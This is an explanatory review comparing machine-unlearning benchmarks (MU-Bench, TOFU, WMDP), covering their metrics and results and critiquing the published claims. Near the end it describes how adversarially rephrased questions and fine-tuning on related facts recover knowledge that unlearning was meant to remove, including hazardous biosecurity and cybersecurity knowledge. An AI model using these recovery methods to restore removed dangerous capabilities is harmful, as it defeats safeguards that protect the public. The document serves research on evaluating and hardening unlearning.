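Cheng and Amiri also compared the methods' deletion capacity, which is how much data a method can make a model forget before its test score falls. They rank RandLabel and SalUn highest and Bad-T lowest, but give no figures. They think the ranking may show that task loss measures knowledge better than output scores do, but add that the computation Bad-T needs also limits how much it can make a model forget.

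The ranking is flawed because a method that barely changes the model will keep its test score even if it forgets little. Cheng and Amiri credit SalUn with a large capacity on image classification, but their only dataset for that task is CIFAR-100, where they say SalUn failed to forget D_f.

MU-Bench tested the unlearned models on unfamiliar data to see whether unlearning makes a model rely more on biases in its training data. For example, models trained on IMDB judged reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, and models trained on chats summarised news articles. NegGrad seriously harmed performance, while the other methods had little effect. The results are better evidence of general robustness than of bias, since NegGrad also harmed performance on familiar data.

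More computation lowered the D_f score fairly predictably for every method except SCRUB, whose score depended on when it switched between forgetting and repairing. NegGrad and SCRUB lowered the score fastest. Bad-T was slower because each step processes samples from both D_f and D_r.

In both versions of the paper, the appendix gives the same five numbers both as attack success rates and as hours. They fit better as hours, because Bad-T, which is slow, has the highest number (14.7) and NegGrad, which does the least work, has the lowest (8.6). This is only an inference, and Bad-T was slightly faster than RandLabel and SalUn in the later speech experiments.

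### Curriculum learning

Curriculum learning trains a model on easy examples first and hard ones later. Cheng and Amiri tried SuperLoss, which gives less weight to samples with a high loss. A hard sample gains weight as its loss falls during training.

This could work against unlearning. When RandLabel gives a memorised image a wrong label, the loss on that image is very high at first, so SuperLoss would treat it as a hard example and reduce its influence. Cheng and Amiri do conclude that SuperLoss generally makes models forget less, but their numbers don't show this:

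| Average score on D_f | Without SuperLoss | With SuperLoss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 55.5 | 56.4 |
| IMDB | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| DDI-2013 | 53.4 | 61.9 |
| NLVR2 | 58.1 | 58.2 |
| Speech Commands | 42.8 | 17.4 |
| UCF101 | 76.6 | 77.0 |
| SAMSum | 28.5 | 19.2 |
| BioFact | 17.4 | 17.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 21.1 | 20.9 |
| Average | 46.9 | 44.1 |

The score rose on four datasets, fell on four and stayed the same on one. The overall average fell, which would mean slightly more forgetting, but the drop is entirely due to Speech Commands. Without that dataset, both averages are 47.4.

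Cheng and Amiri found a similar drop in their speech paper, from 44.7 to 17.3, and called it a significant improvement. The 44.7 is close to the average of the five D_f scores on Speech Commands, which were about 95% for RandLabel and SalUn and about 11% for the other three methods. Most of the drop must therefore have come from RandLabel and SalUn. There are no test scores with SuperLoss, so the drop could reflect either better forgetting or the kind of collapse that the other three methods had already suffered.

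### LoRA and the 50% threshold

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here α is a scaling constant, and the rank r sets the size of A and B. For a layer with d inputs and k outputs, LoRA trains r(d + k) numbers instead of dk. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, LoRA with rank 16 trains 0.8% as many numbers as full fine-tuning.

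Cheng and Amiri tried LoRA with 50%, 20% and 10% of the usual number of trainable parameters. The first version of their paper gives these scores, apparently for D_f, across deletion ratios from 2% to 10%:

| Method | Normal training | 50% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| RandLabel | 0.3–0.4 | 0.3–0.4 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Bad-T | 0.5 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.6–0.7 | 0.6–0.7 |
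| SCRUB | 0.4–0.5 | 0.3–0.4 | 0.6–0.7 | 0.6–0.7 |
| SalUn | 0.2–0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

MU-Bench concludes that unlearning fails when fewer than 50% of the parameters are trainable, even with a higher learning rate or longer training. But it tested nothing between 20% and 50%, so for four of the methods the threshold could be anywhere in that range. NegGrad shows no threshold. Training 50% of the parameters is also hardly "low-rank", because it would take a rank of 192 in a layer with 768 inputs and outputs.

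In *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models*, Liu (2026) later unlearned by training far fewer parameters, only 0.14% of the model's total. Before unlearning, the model revealed invented private facts it had learned, such as phone numbers, in 49.4% of its answers to the relevant questions. Gradient ascent (another name for NegGrad) cut this to 9.7%, while accuracy on harmless questions about the same people fell from 65.3% to 62.1%. Reducing the rate to 1% lowered that accuracy to 37%.

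Liu's test was easier in one way, because the model had learned the private facts through the same small set of parameters that unlearning later changed, whereas MU-Bench's classifiers learned their data through the whole network. Liu's result still fits the NegGrad row of the LoRA table.

The rank still matters, but at a much smaller scale. *LUNE* (2025) compared ranks from 2 to 32 in language models and found that 8 or 16 offered the best balance, while 2 and 4 did worse. In *Recover-to-Forget* (2025), forgetting improved on all four datasets as the rank rose from 2 to 16. The choice of training data can also matter. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), gradient ascent with LoRA scored 0.109 for forgetting by itself and 0.789 within the paper's framework for finding related knowledge, but the higher score came with larger losses in reasoning and nearby knowledge.

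Together, these results rule out 50% as a general minimum. But they come from models that generate text, so a higher threshold could still apply to small classifiers that must forget random samples.

*BLADE* (2026), which trains about 0.2% of a 7-billion-parameter model, lists easy reversal as another advantage of LoRA. Switching off the added matrices restores the original model, so mistakes are easy to undo. This is also a risk for deletion requests, because anyone who has the files can restore the model that retains information from the deleted data, unless the owner merges the added matrices into the original weights and destroys the old copy.

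## Choosing between MU-Bench, TOFU and WMDP

MU-Bench tests whether a method can remove randomly chosen samples from a model. The owner of a language model may instead want to remove facts about one person, which TOFU covers, or knowledge of a dangerous subject, which WMDP covers. TOFU and WMDP both date from early 2024.

### TOFU: forgetting people who never existed

For *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, 4,000 pairs in all. They specified details such as each author's birthplace, birth year and genre. In an earlier trial without these details, GPT-4 gave most authors birth years in the 1970s and repeatedly used "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers" in the book titles.

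TOFU fine-tuned two language models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 question-answer pairs about its fictitious authors. Llama's answers improved from 0.36 to 0.98 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. Because the authors are fictitious, the models could only have learned about them from fine-tuning. Producing the retrained model therefore takes little compute, since it only requires fine-tuning the same base model again without the authors to be forgotten. TOFU has three deletion sets, with 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the total).

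The main measurement is the truth ratio, which compares how probable the model finds wrong and right answers to a question q:

R = [average over wrong answers â of P(â | q)^(1/|â|)] / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|)

Here |â| is the number of tokens in an answer, and the exponent keeps long answers from being treated as less probable just because of their length. The correct answer, ã, is a paraphrase, since the model may have memorised the original wording. The five wrong answers are in the same style, for example "Romance" for an author of historical fiction. If the model gives the right answer a typical token probability of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.2, the ratio is 0.25.

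A model that knows nothing about an author won't always have a ratio of 1, because some answers are easy to guess. One invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, comes from Kuwait City. Maini and colleagues therefore compute the truth ratio for every forgotten question in both the unlearned and the retrained model, and compare the two sets of values with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

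D = max over x of |F_unlearned(x) − F_retrained(x)|

F(x) is the share of questions with a truth ratio of x or less. The **forget quality** is the p-value of the test. A value near 1 means the test detected no real difference between the models, and a value below 0.05 means they are clearly different.

A high p-value is weaker evidence when there are few questions. By the paper's formula, forget quality stays above 0.05 until D reaches about 0.30 in the 1% setting, which has 40 questions, and about 0.10 in the 10% setting, which has 400.

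A model that outputs gibberish can also get high forget quality, because it assigns equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers. TOFU therefore has a second score, **model utility**, which combines answer probability, ROUGE and the truth ratio on three sets of questions: the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world. The score is the harmonic mean of the nine results, so a single bad result lowers it sharply. With eight results of 0.9 and one of 0.05, the ordinary mean is 0.81 but the harmonic mean is 0.31.

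In TOFU, Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods, and all failed. When Llama had to forget two authors, forget quality never rose above 0.01. With more authors to forget, some methods scored well but made the model useless. One of the four was gradient ascent, or NegGrad, and TOFU's results give little support to Cheng and Amiri's view that it is more promising for generating text than for classification.

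Better methods soon followed. In June 2024, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* reported a forget quality of 0.99 for forgetting two authors, using the fine-tuned Llama model released with TOFU.

### WMDP: forgetting a dangerous subject

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) focuses on what a model can do, regardless of what data it learned from. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000.

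The WMDP questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They cover material that leads up to it or is closely related to it, and the researchers removed anything their experts considered too sensitive to publish. They kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private test. Models did about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which is some evidence that the public questions are a good proxy.

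WMDP has no list of training samples to delete, because nobody knows which documents taught the model the subject. Researchers instead get collections of related papers and web documents to use for unlearning. The method should lower accuracy on questions that were not used for unlearning. Researchers test general ability separately, mainly with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and MT-Bench, which rates conversation. Li and colleagues unlearned only biosecurity and cybersecurity, because they were unsure whether removing chemistry knowledge would be worth the damage to the model.

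Their method is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). It changes the model's activations instead of training it on new answers, by minimising

‖h′(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h′(x_r) − h(x_r)‖²

where h and h′ are the activations of the original and unlearned models at one layer, x_f is text on the dangerous subject and x_r is ordinary text. The vector u is a fixed random direction, and c and α are constants that the user sets. The first term pushes the activations for dangerous text towards a meaningless target, while the second keeps the others where they were.

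An earlier version of the paper used a forerunner called CUT, which pushed the activations towards those of a model told that it was a novice in the subject. It gives these accuracies, where guessing would score 25%:

| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after SCRUB | 45.2% | 38.4% | 53.7% |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
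| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Li and colleagues describe the same pattern for RMU, which greatly lowered WMDP scores with little loss of general ability. SCRUB, one of the five methods in MU-Bench, lowered the scores less and harmed general ability more.

But the overall MMLU score obscures losses in individual subjects. CUT preserved the model's knowledge of college biology and computer science but badly damaged its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which doctors and security staff need. As one remedy, Li and colleagues suggest giving most users the unlearned model and approved researchers the original.

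### The three compared

| | MU-Bench | TOFU | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be forgotten | A random 1–10% of a dataset | Everything about 2, 10 or 20 invented authors | Hazardous knowledge |
| Are the training samples known? | Yes, except for the image generator and two language models | Yes | No, only related documents |
| Standard of success | Low score on D_f, high scores on D_r and D_Test | Truth ratios like a retrained model's, with high utility | Accuracy near 25%, with general ability intact |
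| Models in the original paper | 20 architectures for different data types | Llama-2-7B, Phi-1.5 | Language models such as Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B |
| Data | Images, text, image-text pairs, speech, video | Text | Text |
| Question it answers | Does a method work on many kinds of task? | Does the model behave as if it had never read about these people? | Has the model lost a dangerous ability? |

#### A user's recordings in a speech classifier

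Suppose a company trains a model to recognise spoken commands, and a customer asks it to delete her 40 recordings. The company knows exactly which samples to remove, and the model only chooses from a list of keywords. MU-Bench is a sensible place to compare methods for this case because it has the right task and several speech models, while TOFU and WMDP are no help.

Its deletion sets are a poor match, though. The smallest one for Speech Commands has about 850 random clips and may leave other clips of the same voices in D_r. The company should put all of one speaker's recordings in D_f, as UnSLU-BENCH does, and use MU-Bench's code with that split.

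The company should also aim for a D_f score that matches the model's accuracy on speakers who weren't in its training data, rather than the lowest possible score. A keyword model is small enough that the company could retrain it once to check the result.

#### A person's facts in a language model

A private individual might appear in one web article, and a chatbot might be able to repeat what the article said. Maini and colleagues designed TOFU with almost exactly this case in mind, and its two-author setting is the closest match. TOFU also limits the computation a method may use in proportion to the amount of data to forget, which matters to a company that receives many small requests.

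Cheng and Amiri chose real celebrities for MU-Bench's BioFact task because language models learn about them during pretraining. Models learn TOFU's facts later, in a short round of fine-tuning, which may make those facts easier to remove.

Deeb and Roger (2024) give evidence for this worry in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They conclude that testing on facts learned in fine-tuning may make unlearning look more robust than it is for facts learned in pretraining.

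TOFU uses invented people, so an unlearned model can be compared with one retrained without the facts to be forgotten. Retraining Alpaca or Vicuna without every mention of a celebrity would be too expensive, so a BioFact score of, say, 20% has no such baseline, and some of the correct answers could be guesses. Maini and colleagues accept that teaching facts only through fine-tuning is a limitation, but they chose it to control what the model had seen.

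They also question whether famous people are a good test. It is unclear what forgetting a former president would mean for a model when he appears in so many documents, and public figures have less need to be forgotten. The people in BioFact are therefore unrealistic test cases, though its training is realistic. For this case, TOFU is the better first test, and a second test should use real but obscure facts from the model's original training data.

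#### Dangerous knowledge in a language model

In the third case, a company wants to release a language model that can't help with building weapons. The company can't name the documents that teach this. A retrained model would be the wrong standard anyway, because a model retrained without 1,000 of the relevant papers could learn the same things from others. WMDP is the right choice because the company needs to know what the model can still do.

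The company would unlearn with the document collections, check that accuracy is near 25%, and then look at scores on harmless subjects close to the dangerous one, as well as the MMLU average. Accuracy far below 25% would be a bad sign, because a model can avoid the right answers that reliably only if it still has the information to identify them. A low WMDP score is more informative than a high one because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model that can answer questions about the separate facts may still be unable to combine them into a working plan.

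### What a pass is worth now

TOFU and WMDP both use fixed questions, while a determined user can keep rephrasing theirs. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. Microsoft Research, which worked on the study with the University of Massachusetts Amherst, summarised it in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (November 2026).

They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all of TOFU and applied six unlearning methods. Two of the methods change only what goes into the model along with the question. Their forget quality was poor with 2 authors to forget and almost zero with 20.

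The other four methods, RMU, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO, change the model itself. The last three penalise it for giving the answer it is meant to forget. SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO, and AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers.

Gupta and colleagues attacked these four models in the two-author setting. A second language model wrote adversarial versions of the 40 questions in eight styles and revised the ones that failed. A third model scored how much of the correct answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

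| Method | Forget quality | Responses that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

SimNPO had an almost perfect forget quality, yet its leak rate was only 13 points below that of the unprotected model. When the researchers simply translated the questions into seven other languages, 3% of the responses leaked. But that test counted overlapping words, so the two rates aren't comparable.

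The leak rates probably overstate how much the models remembered. A person checked ten of the judge's decisions and disagreed with three, including two where the judge had counted a wrong answer as a leak. The paper's main example of a recovered fact is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model could have guessed from his name. The right comparison is with a model that never trained on the two authors, under the same attack. SimNPO would have worked almost as well as possible if that model "leaked" 70% of the time, but would have mostly failed if it leaked 20%.

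Even so, the study shows that measuring forget quality can't replace attacking the model. Forget quality can miss large differences when the test has only 40 questions, and it measures the probability of prewritten answers rather than what the model writes when attacked. The methods also scored well when the model had to forget 20 authors, where forget quality is a stricter test, but Gupta and colleagues didn't attack those models.

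For WMDP, the worry is that further training can restore the removed knowledge. Li and colleagues report that an automated attack on the unlearned Yi-34B still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, although it had broken the original model in fewer than 50. But Deeb and Roger used a stronger attacker, who can fine-tune the model on some of the supposedly removed facts and then test it on others. This restored at least 88% of the models' accuracy before unlearning, including for models treated with RMU. Anyone who can download a model's weights can try this, so a company is less exposed if it keeps its weights private and offers no fine-tuning.

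Attacks of this kind can also mislead. *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues) shows that some of them teach the model new information, so the tester recovers knowledge that the test added. Three of TOFU's creators co-wrote the paper. Deeb and Roger's separation of training facts from test facts partly addresses this problem.

Unlearning can also cause damage that a good MMLU or utility score doesn't rule out, because those tests use a fixed set of questions. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) searched for harmless questions that the original model could answer. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7% of them.

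Failing TOFU or WMDP is therefore a good reason to drop a method. Passing either is a reason to keep testing the method, but does not prove that a deletion request has been honoured or that a model is safe to release.

### Shared code and newer benchmarks

Anyone working only with language models no longer has to choose between TOFU and WMDP, because OpenUnlearning (Dorna and colleagues, 2025) includes both in one codebase. Gupta and colleagues used it for their TOFU experiments, where they measured forget quality, utility and a privacy score based on membership inference. These measures didn't always agree. In the two-author setting, NPO and AltPO had the same forget quality, but NPO's privacy score was 29.4 and AltPO's was −5.4, where 0 is best.

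Tests that combine images and text have moved towards large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *CLEAR* (Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues, 2024) gave TOFU's invented authors artificial faces, in 3,770 captioned images. The model has to forget both the biography and the face. A combined score measures how much information about the deleted people remains in the model. The original model scored 0.35 and a retrained model 0.19. SCRUB left the score at 0.36. Gradient ascent cut it to zero, but also wiped out performance on the people the model was supposed to remember. The best compromise was a method that trains the model to prefer "I don't know", which scored 0.22 with little other damage.

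Forget quality barely distinguished these models. The original model scored 0.85 without any unlearning, and the "I don't know" method scored 0.84.

UMU-Bench is a separate benchmark for vision-language models, not a new version of MU-Bench. CLEAR, UMU-Bench and SALMUBench suit image-and-text work better than MU-Bench's NLVR2 task, which has only two possible answers. All three still need Khan and colleagues' checks for duplicates and prior memorisation.

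TOFU and WMDP also make it easier to compare a new method with other people's results. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language models. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses WMDP and Zephyr-7B. It reports lower biosecurity and cybersecurity scores than RMU, with slightly better general knowledge. Cheng and Amiri reused MU-Bench's five methods and its Speech Commands task in a 2025 speech paper, but UnSLU-BENCH and Data-Unlearn-Bench each use their own deletion sets.
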